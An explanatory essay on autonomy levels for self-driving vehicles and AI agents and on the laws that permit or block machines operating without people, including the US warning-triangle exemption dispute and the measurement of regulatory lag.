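# Should the law permit fully autonomous operation? Machine capability, legal permission and the gap between them

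## What counts as the highest level of autonomy?

Autonomous operation means that a machine carries out a task without a person working alongside it. Lifts and thermostats have done so for generations, and few people worry about whether the law should allow it. The legal question became serious when machines started doing work that the law had always assumed a person would do, such as driving a taxi across a city or working through a long job on a computer. Some machines now do this work unsupervised. Whether the law permits this depends on the country, the task and sometimes the wording of a rule written before the machine existed.

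Full autonomy is operation in which no person performs the task, approves the machine's steps or stands ready to take over. The definition concerns what people have to do, not how capable the machine is. It means little unless the operating conditions are specified, because a car may need nobody on a well-mapped city street but be unable to drive itself on a mountain track. Engineers and AI researchers have drawn up several scales to make the idea precise, but they disagree about what the highest level should be.

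### The six levels of driving automation

The best-known scale is for road vehicles and dates from 2014. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization. The scale covers steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it, but not deciding where to go and when. A feature's level depends on how much of the covered work it does, on who takes over when a part fails or conditions become unsuitable, and on whether it works everywhere or only within limits.

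| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person in reserve | Within limits |
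| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Within limits |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Automatic emergency braking is level 0 because it acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control is level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is level 1. A level 2 feature steers as well. The person behind the wheel is still driving, both legally and technically, but many owners misunderstand this because the car seems to be driving itself. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the standard, offers the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, labels levels 0 to 2 "You Drive, You Monitor".

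At level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request and notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. If they fall asleep, the car is still level 3, not level 4, because they still have those duties even though they are performing them badly.

At level 4, the system no longer needs a person ready to take over. When something fails, it has to bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lamps and summoning help. A level 4 feature that works only on motorways alerts the person in the driver's seat shortly before the exit, because they will have to drive the rest of the way. If that person stays asleep, the car stops safely by itself.

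The limits in the last column of the table are called the operational design domain. They are the places, speeds, weather, times of day and road types for which the makers designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Levels 1 to 4 all have such a domain, but level 5 has none, so a level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. It may still pull over for a white-out or a flooded road, as a sensible driver would.

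This explains why level 4 is in service and level 5 is not. A level 4 developer chooses the domain in which the system must work. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everything else out. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, chose a harder domain, the streets of particular cities, and has carried passengers there without a driver since 2020. Its cars are still level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*), and adding another city enlarges the domain without removing its limits. A level 5 developer cannot set such limits. If the system is designed to exclude even one condition that local drivers cope with, such as heavy snow, it is level 4. No company runs a level 5 service, and according to NHTSA consumers cannot buy a level 4 car either, so the public uses level 4 as passengers.

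Even then, people work in the background. In another of SAE International's examples, a level 4 car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over; a remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to go on. SAE International does not count this as driving, because the system still does all the steering, braking and watching. If a fleet relied on remote staff to take over when the system failed, even occasionally, it would be running a level 3 service. Remote assistance is common enough that AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, published guidance in August on how to train, qualify and assess the people who do it. A level 4 car therefore needs no human to keep it safe, but it may well need one to finish the trip.

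SAE International says that the level numbers are labels and do not rank features by merit or sophistication. A level 3 system that works on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer than a level 4 airport shuttle. Levels also apply to features rather than to whole vehicles. One vehicle can offer level 1 cruise control, level 3 driving in traffic jams and level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of whichever feature is engaged. The biggest difficulty for lawmakers is that the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify it. A statute that simply allowed "level 4 vehicles" would therefore rely on the manufacturer's own classification.

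### Two scales for AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal, for example by using a computer, though this definition is contested. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of the term and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, emphasise different properties when they use it. It is therefore unsurprising that more than one scale of autonomy exists for agents.

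*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for opinions, and the user can send comments but may be unable to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

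Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. This is a problem for anyone hoping to write this scale into law, because an agent that waits for approval may be waiting for a second program, in which case no person is involved.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look at the program instead of the user. Their question is who controls what the software does next. On the lowest rung, the simple processor, the model produces some text and the program carries on as its author wrote it. A router lets the model choose between paths. On the third rung, the tool call, the model chooses a function and the inputs to give it. A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next, though people still determine which functions exist. On the top rung the model writes new code and runs it, and that last human decision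 is gone. (As the title says, the researchers think nobody should build this.)

The two scales can rank the same system very differently. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs continuously in the background and does large volumes of sums unsupervised. On the scale based on the user's role, it is at or near the top, because the user has nothing left to do. On the scale based on control of the program, it is on the third rung or perhaps the fourth, because a person decided that it could calculate and do nothing else. On the driving scale, it would be a level 4 system, because it runs unattended but only within a tiny domain.

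A coding agent that writes and runs new programs but must get a person's approval before each run is level 4 at most when classified by the user's role. In Mitchell and colleagues' table it belongs in the top row, with the models that create and execute new code. However, they reserve "fully autonomous" for code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", and an approval rule might count as such a constraint. A law that regulates only the top level would cover the calculator under one scale and quite possibly the coding agent under the other. The coding agent could do more damage, especially if the person approving its programs has stopped reading them.

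### Capability, permission and use

It is easy to confuse what a system can do alone (capability) with what the law lets it do alone (permission) and what its operator actually lets it do alone (use).

Feng and colleagues use a worked example to separate an agent's capability from how much of it the developer chooses to use. They keep the model, its tools, the computer it runs on and the request the same, and change only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is an operator, the user decides what to look up and when to analyse data, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked and completes lines of code. When the user is an approver, the user says beforehand which actions need permission. The agent then makes its own plan and picks its own datasets, and interrupts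 only for a login, an access key or confirmation of the report's format. When the user is an observer, the agent plans, downloads, programs, writes and revises, and delivers a finished report with figures.

The same essay shows how hard it is to separate an agent's capability from the autonomy it is given. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose letting an agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, it gets a little more human help in each round until it passes, and the least help it needs determines its level. But this measures what the agent can do. An agent that could finish alone, but whose developer makes it ask first, would score level 5 on the test while operating at level 4.

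The difference between capability and permission is clearest in driving. Suppose a company designs a level 4 car, but the rules for road tests require a test driver who watches and intervenes. The law for now permits only supervised operation, so the car operates under supervision, but SAE International says it is still level 4 because its design has not changed. Likewise, a system that could drive on every road in the United States would remain level 5 if Canadian law stopped it at the border.

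Automated systems can also go unused where the law permits them. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes how BMW and Mercedes-Benz put level 3 systems on sale in Germany, where they are legal. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. BMW is now dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to do much the same. Slow regulation elsewhere contributed, but so did cost and weak demand, so the law is not always the reason a capable machine goes unused.

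Few rules set the level of autonomy at which an AI agent may run. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies issue certificates setting a maximum level. Until a system like this exists, developers and their customers mostly decide how agents are used.

### Do levels mislead lawmakers?

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined eleven legal, policy and industry definitions of agentic AI and found that several treat autonomy as a quantity. The EU's AI Act refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same phrase. They say this gets the engineering wrong. A chatbot produces text and stops, whereas an agent is a model running in a loop. Other software reads the model's text as a command, carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until some condition ends it. In their view,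 the loop makes an agent a different kind of system from a chatbot. A law that ranks both on one scale, based only on how much a human is present, will burden harmless chatbots and still miss the decisions that matter, such as which tools the developer connected and what the agent may write to.

They also warn that if a regulator reserves the word "agentic" for levels 4 and 5, level 3 agents that already plan and act with tools get a safe harbour. Carmaking offers some support for this worry. Manufacturers carry the liability from level 3 upwards, and S&P Global finds them putting their effort into hands-free "level 2+" systems, which leave responsibility with the driver. Level 2+ is an industry label for systems just below the liability threshold, and it does not exist in the standard, which forbids fractional levels.

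Still, the objection proves less than it seems to. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action, and that comes in degrees. A developer can require confirmation for payments but not for web searches. A scale of levels can also show a change of kind. Mitchell and colleagues give the loop its own level, and the driving levels are separate categories defined by who does which job. The criticism does apply to statutes that mention "levels" without defining them.

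Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that rules without gradations risk applying one standard to very different agents, which would needlessly obstruct some and leave others dangerously unsupervised. They take the driving automation scale as their model. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a review of that scale's first ten years, credits it with giving engineers a common vocabulary that later expanded to include the human roles. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as only one of four properties that matter, alongside an agent's ability to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle, and a single number cannot represent all four.

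SAE International concedes that its levels combine who does what with the conditions under which they do it. As a partial remedy, it says that for levels 1 to 4 an accurate description needs both the level and the operational design domain. One of its examples is "Level 4, at low speeds, in designated urban centers", and a regulator could write a permit in those terms. An equivalent description of an AI agent would have to list the tools it can use, the data it can change and the actions that need a person's approval.

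## How does the law keep a capable machine from operating alone?

Some of the laws that keep machines from working alone date from a time when nobody expected a machine to do the job, and they refer to a driver or a driver's foot. Others limit the number of machines, require a person to do part of the work, or prohibit the use outright. Few specify a level of automation and an operational design domain, as a permit could. Lawmakers need to distinguish between these kinds of law. They can redraft a rule about foot pedals without losing much, but adapting a right to have a human reconsider a decision to machines would abolish it, because the purpose of that right is human involvement.

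### Rules written for a human operator

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a 1968 treaty that keeps traffic rules consistent between countries. Article 8 says that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", who must be able to control it at all times. This requirement caused trouble well before any car could drive itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) describes new wording that carmakers proposed because of doubts about whether even driver assistance systems were compatible with the duty of control.

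The treaty's members kept the requirement but added Article 34bis, in force since July 2022. Under the text in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2021), the Dutch government's official publications, the requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system is in control and meets both domestic technical regulations and domestic law on operation. So the treaty now treats an empty car as if it had a driver, provided that national law allows the car to run. According to the United Nations memorandum on the amendment, members wanted a consistent approach "under conditions that are acceptable to them". Article 34bis removes an obstacle but does not itself give anyone permission, so nothing changes in a country that passes no law of its own.

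The United States never joined the 1968 convention. Its legal obstacles to autonomous driving include the federal standards for how cars are built, which manufacturers certify that they meet. The standard for light vehicle brakes requires that the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026).

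This rule restricts the car's design but doesn't require anyone to sit in it. Waymo's taxis are converted ordinary cars, so they comply because they still have pedals, though nobody uses them. The rule is a problem for companies that design vehicles without manual controls, as Tesla did with its Cybercab. General Motors stopped work on one such vehicle, the Origin, in 2024, a decision that Transport Topics (2026) attributes partly to uncertainty about the rules on manual controls.

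In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that have no manual controls. According to The Brake Report (2026), cars with controls would face every existing rule. Cars without them would have to stop within the same distances from the same 100 km/h, but the manufacturer would specify how testers apply the brakes, because there would be no pedal to press with a force of 65 to 500 newtons. The comment period ran until 26 August. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that in July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering wheel requirement too.

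### Caps and exemptions

Until a standard changes, a manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. The company names the standards it cannot meet and argues for an exemption on one of a few statutory grounds, such as that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA can ask for more information before it publishes the application for comment. It then decides and gives its reasons. An exemption based on overall safety lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months.

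Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied for an exemption from eight standards, including those for lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and crash protection. NHTSA granted an exemption that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and lets the company put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.

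Morrison told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox exceed the performance that the waived standards require, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately (Carrier Management, 2026). An exemption from a rule about mirrors or pedals settles whether the vehicle is acceptable as equipment, but does little to establish how well the software drives.

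The cap does address that, though crudely. It limits the damage if the agency has misjudged the vehicle, since no more than 5,000 can enter service over the two years. But Congress fixed that limit in statute regardless of how good a system is, so Zoox cannot earn a higher one during the exemption by driving well. NHTSA has meanwhile tried to make the process easier. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) lists a simpler application among the July measures, along with a rule that lets vehicles built before an exemption qualify for one.

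### Compulsory human involvement

European law has a different sort of barrier, a rule whose purpose is to keep a human involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

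Article 22 has three exceptions to its requirement for human involvement before a decision. An organisation may let the machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, put their point of view and contest the outcome.

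The EU's restriction applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produces, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another way around the restriction in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it.

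Article 22 may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and to let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Britain, which inherited the GDPR, had already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction with a general permission, subject to safeguards, but keeps the tighter rule for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

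Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Their makers must build them so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone competent.

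Article 14 requires a person to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. Still, full autonomy means that nobody stands ready to take over, and Article 14 nearly rules that out for high-risk uses. Driverless cars are mostly exempt because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules.

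Under the Act as originally adopted, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed keeping the article's wording but postponing its application, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Outright bans

Some laws prohibit a machine from doing a task alone and offer no way to apply for an exemption. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative work but may not let it "make independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

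Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, similarly bans using AI to predict, solely from a profile or an assessment of personality, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human's assessment when that assessment already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. The same software could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how it is used.

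Neither ban has an exception for a system that performs well. Zoox could show that its vehicle was as safe as a compliant one, but a company with a chatbot that outperformed Illinois therapists could not apply for an exemption and would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

### The warning triangle dispute

The best-documented case of an old rule obstructing a new machine is the US requirement to place warning devices around a stopped truck. When a commercial truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than a normal traffic stop, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and set out the devices within ten minutes. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), one device goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one about 100 feet away towards approaching traffic, and one about 100 feet away in the other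 direction. The devices must be three reflective triangles or at least six flares. The requirement dates from 1972, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to set them out.

In 2023, Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, and Waymo, which then had a trucking division, asked for an exemption so they could use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab. The exemption had to cover three rules because separate provisions specify the type of device and require lamps on trucks to shine steadily.

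Waymo and Aurora submitted two studies. In the one Waymo sponsored, Virginia Tech researchers had 48 people drive round a test track and encounter a stopped truck, some by day and some at night. Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate, first with warning beacons and then with triangles, and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. Both companies concluded that beacons worked at least as well as triangles.

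The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused the exemption in December 2024. By law it may grant one only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as keeping the rule. Its decision, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), gives many reasons of varying quality. On the test track, 9 of 12 drivers noticed the truck with the beacon just past a curve in daylight, compared with 12 of 12 for the truck with triangles. In groups that small, a difference of three could easily be chance. In Aurora's study, slightly more motorists reacted to beacons overall, but slightly fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons had been on for only about 64 minutes in total.

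Other objections were stronger. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether motorists were reacting to the beacon or to a large truck. A person switched on the lights in both studies, so neither tested whether an automated truck would do so reliably. The companies also wanted the exemption to cover every operator of autonomous trucks in the country and to allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

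Aurora sued in January 2025, arguing that FMCSA had demanded proof it had never had for its own rule, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking’s triangle-shaped problem goes to court*. The criticism was fair, because FMCSA had itself written that there was "presently no consensus as to whether, how, when, and to what extent" warning devices affect the behaviour of passing motorists, and that it had never done experimental research on the question. The law required the agency to compare beacons with the safety that triangles provide, which nobody had measured. After the refusal, FMCSA began planning its own experiment with 256 drivers.

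The rule may not have required a person on board, although the companies had told FMCSA in their application that compliance was "not feasible" without one. Two weeks after FMCSA refused the application, an Aurora executive wrote that the refusal would not prevent the company from complying when it launched driverless trucks that April (Fisher (2025), in *Standing Up for Safety*). Compliance would presumably have meant keeping staff within ten minutes of any breakdown, which is possible on one route in Texas but ruinously expensive across a continent. For a national fleet, the rule was therefore close to a ban in practice.

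The Trump administration at first kept defending the refusal. But in October 2025, days after the Senate confirmed a new head of FMCSA, the agency gave Aurora a waiver, and Aurora moved to drop its case. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) corrected several faults the agency had found in the original request. It set the colour and minimum height of the beacons and required a backup power source. It lasted three months at a time. Carriers had to report within five days any crash in which the beacons were on or should have been on, and they could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Any other operator of level 4 trucks could join by certifying that it met the terms, and Kodiak, a competitor, did so.

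Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarises Aurora's evidence that 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles in the first three months of the waiver, with the beacons on for almost ten hours and no faults or collisions while they were flashing. The mileage is irrelevant because a beacon does nothing while the truck is moving. Ten hours without a crash shows that the lights switch on, but it cannot show that they protect people as well as triangles do. Crashes into stopped trucks are so rare that ten hours with triangles would very probably have passed without one too.

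In October 2026, FMCSA granted the exemption until October 2031. The beacons must come on within five minutes instead of ten, and operators must file annual reports. The agency also relied on studies of passing drivers, which are better evidence than the ten hours. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) reports that motorists in these studies began to brake or change lanes further from the truck when they saw beacons.

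But FMCSA had changed how it treated unusual cases. In 2024 it faulted the companies for not addressing how beacons would perform on a truck lying on its side. When the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, raised the same problem in 2026, FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too and that it had "no data suggesting" that beacons would fail more often. The lack of data, which had counted against the beacons in 2024, now counted in their favour. Tighter conditions justify part of this change, but the hazard of an overturned truck was the same in both years.

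An exemption expires, and a later administration could withdraw it. Section 5405 of the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would make cab-mounted beacons "permissible warning devices" by statute and forbid FMCSA to disallow them later, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks*. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. It was still not law in November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged Congress to abandon it. If the bill passes, FMCSA will be unable to go back to requiring triangles for driverless trucks, even if its own experiment shows that triangles work better.

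### Telling an accident from a safeguard

A rule can be an accidental barrier, which blocks a machine only because the rule's drafters never imagined it, or a deliberate safeguard, which keeps a person involved because someone decided that a person should be there. The rule's date helps to distinguish the two, since nobody in 1968 or 1972 was trying to stop driverless vehicles, but its purpose is a better guide.

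NHTSA applied a test of purpose in March 2026, when it proposed to stop requiring a gear display in vehicles without manual controls. The display helps a person drive, and where no person drives, it no longer meets the same safety need, so the agency could drop it without replacing it. Cars still need to stop, so NHTSA would keep the stopping distances and drop only the requirement that the brake be operated by foot. Oncoming traffic also still needs the warning that the triangles provide. Even if the triangle rule is an accident, whether the substitute gives an equally good warning has to be settled by experiment.

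The same bill that would legalise the beacons would also require a human operator on board any automated truck or bus that carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Its drafters wrote this provision with autonomous vehicles in mind and chose to keep a person on board. One can disagree with that choice, but the fact that the rule stops a machine from working alone is no objection to it, because the drafters intended that effect.

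Accidental barriers can also become deliberate ones. Unions that opposed driverless trucks had backed unsuccessful state bills to require human safety operators. The triangle rule had much the same effect as those bills would have had, and the unions fought to keep it. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) says that this opposition convinced the Biden administration to refuse the exemption. The refusal gives only technical grounds, several of them sound, so the claim is hard to confirm. But once FMCSA knew how its rule affected driverless trucks, keeping the rule was a choice, and the agency owed a justification for that effect as well as for requiring the triangles.

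The opposite mistake is to overlook work that a rule got done without mentioning it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a driver involved in an accident is expected to stop and help anyone who is hurt. Article 34bis treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied without a human driver, but it does not supply anyone to give first aid. A trucker who walks back to place a warning triangle might also notice smoke from a tyre or a spilled load. Before removing a barrier, a regulator can list what the person did, written down or not, and ask who or what will do each of those things afterwards. If a task is left with nobody to do it, the rule was protecting something, whether or not its drafters intended it to.

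If beacons are as safe as triangles, human truckers should have them too, since they would no longer have to walk along a motorway at night. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) reports that FMCSA accepts that beacons could spare drivers that danger and has suggested that a future rulemaking might consider it. For now, a trucker who breaks down must still get out and place the triangles by hand.

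## How far does the law lag behind technology, and does it always lag?

The dispute over warning triangles lasted from 2023, when two companies asked to use beacons, until October 2025, when FMCSA first let them do so. Many legal scholars regard such delays as normal. They use the term "pacing problem" for the general difficulty that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), argued that social, political, economic and legal systems change slowly, while technology changes almost at once. The name comes from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he wrote that, as a result, some problems come under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all.

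Some of the slowness is deliberate. Carp (2018) notes in *Autonomous Vehicles* that an American bill has to pass two houses and then go to the president, and that Congress adds committees and three readings, all of which helps keep a passing enthusiasm from becoming law. Legislatures also face more problems than they have time for. Agencies can often act without a new statute, but they have slowed down too. Dickinson (2026) describes in *Law Proofing the Future* how cost-benefit analysis, executive review and the threat of lawsuits have made even routine rules slow to write, as agency lawyers try to anticipate how a judge would read them.

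A faster legislature would still need to know what to regulate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then companies have invested in the technology, and customers depend on it.

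The dilemma is real, but it has not made control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares it with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often arrive late and then catch up, as they did with car exhausts. Regulators have done best with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. They have struggled with broad, loosely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. By that reasoning, driverless cars should be one of the easier cases, because crashes are a familiar harm that the authorities already count. AI agents look much harder to regulate because they can do so many different kinds of task.

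### Delay and lag

*Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of research notes on how quickly Western governments respond to inventions, distinguishes two opposite ways the law can be behind. Regulatory delay is the time between a technology becoming feasible and the law giving the permission it needs, during which people go without a machine that works. Regulatory lag applies to technology that needs no permission. It is the time between the technology becoming feasible and the law placing limits on it, when people live with a machine that nobody has checked.

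The law mostly delays driverless cars, because governments had regulated roads, vehicles and drivers for a century before the cars arrived. Companies can usually release new software without permission, so there the law mostly lags behind the technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

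The law can lag behind the same car in two ways, depending on whether a person is in the driver's seat. While Nevada was considering the first American bill on driverless cars, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that they were illegal in all fifty states. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar then at Stanford, argued that no specific law banned them. Google had by then driven its cars more than 100,000 miles on public roads without telling the public. A lawyer for California's motor vehicle department agreed that this was legal, because a person in the car could override any error, but he also said that dozens of the state's laws presumed a human driver. So no law specifically limited the car while an engineer sat in the driver's seat, but it would probably have needed permission that did not exist to drive with the seat empty.

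### What researchers have measured

Hardly anyone has measured either interval. The 2013 notes describe a search for data that found mostly studies of heavily regulated industries such as utilities and insurance. The three estimates in the notes were made by hand, by choosing the date when a technology became feasible and the date of the first serious legal response, and subtracting.

For self-driving cars, the notes put the lag at more than six years. The count runs from 2005, when several vehicles finished a course set by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to Nevada's law of 2011. Those dates are only six years apart, so "more than" presumably reflects the view in the notes that the early laws permitted very little. For high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, the estimate is more than five years, because Congress had still passed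 no law by 2013. For hacking, it is about thirty years, counted from the 1960s, when enthusiasts learned to trick the telephone network into giving them free calls, past the federal hacking statute of 1986 to the first serious prosecutions in the 1990s.

The length of each lag depends on the start and end dates used. Counting from 1998, when high-frequency trading became possible, the lag had already reached fifteen years. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission took only five weeks after the "flash crash" of May 2010 to issue new rules, which halted trading in any of the largest companies' shares that moved 10% within five minutes. The lag for hacking falls from thirty years to about twenty if the count stops at the statute. Three hand-picked cases cannot establish an average, but they suggest that legislatures take years, and that an agency that already has the power to act can move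 within weeks once something has visibly gone wrong.

Comparing places with and without a rule gives firmer results. In a 1979 study of car insurance, price changes took 11 months in states that left prices alone and 21 months in states that regulated them, so regulation apparently added about ten months. For robots run by general AI models, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes measuring separately how long authorities take to learn of a change, how long they take to respond, and how long it takes to redistribute the costs and benefits. It leaves the measuring to future pilot projects.

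Another approach is to classify the gaps instead of measuring how long they last. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, searched the academic literature for places where AI had outpaced American regulation or would do so. He found fifty gaps and sorted them into four types.

| Type of gap | Share | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 42% | It is unclear how a rule applies | Whether weapons the US already owns count as autonomous |
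| Targeting | 26% | A rule covers the wrong cases or misses the right ones | Colorado's drink-driving law may apply to someone whose car is driving itself |
| Obsolescence | 20% | A rule no longer does its job | California's insurance discount rewards safe drivers, but the car is driving |
| Novelty | 12% | The case needs action designed for it | The usual trials do not suit a medical algorithm that keeps learning |

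Only six of the fifty gaps were novel, and Gutierrez concludes that governments can deal with most of AI's challenges by adapting existing rules. The percentages are an imperfect guide because they describe what academics had chosen to write about, include gaps that had not yet opened, and count trivial and grave gaps equally. Easy repairs can also be slow. The triangle rule would be a targeting gap in this scheme, and although the repair was a flashing light, it took a lawsuit and a change of administration to get it.

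### A timeline for driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much the measured lag depends on the starting point, because their history has clear dates. A 2011 Nevada law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and possible licensing. In 2018 Arizona's governor issued an order allowing self-driving vehicles on public roads "with, or without, a person present". In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems. The table gives the interval between each of these steps and each of three dates when someone might have called the cars capable.

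| When the cars became "capable" | Nevada's law (2011) | Arizona's order (2018) | UN regulation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: several finish the DARPA course | 6 years later | 13 years later | 21 years later |
| 2010: Google reveals its supervised driving | 1 year later | 8 years later | 16 years later |
| 2020: Waymo opens a driverless service to the public | 9 years earlier | 2 years earlier | 6 years later |

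The law was therefore anywhere from twenty-one years late to nine years early, depending on which achievement marks the start. The cars of 2005 drove themselves round a desert course, a much easier setting than a city. The cars of 2010 had someone ready to take over. Only the 2020 service was fully autonomous with the public on board, and it too was confined to one area.

The law's delay should be measured from the date when a company was ready and only the law stood in its way. Counting from 2020, when the public service opened in Arizona, can't reveal a delay, because a company can hardly open such a service before the law allows it, even if its cars have been ready for years. Counting from 2005 would include in the delay fifteen years when engineers still had most of the work to do. The request for beacons gives a rough idea of the right date for the trucks, but no public record settles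 it for the taxis.

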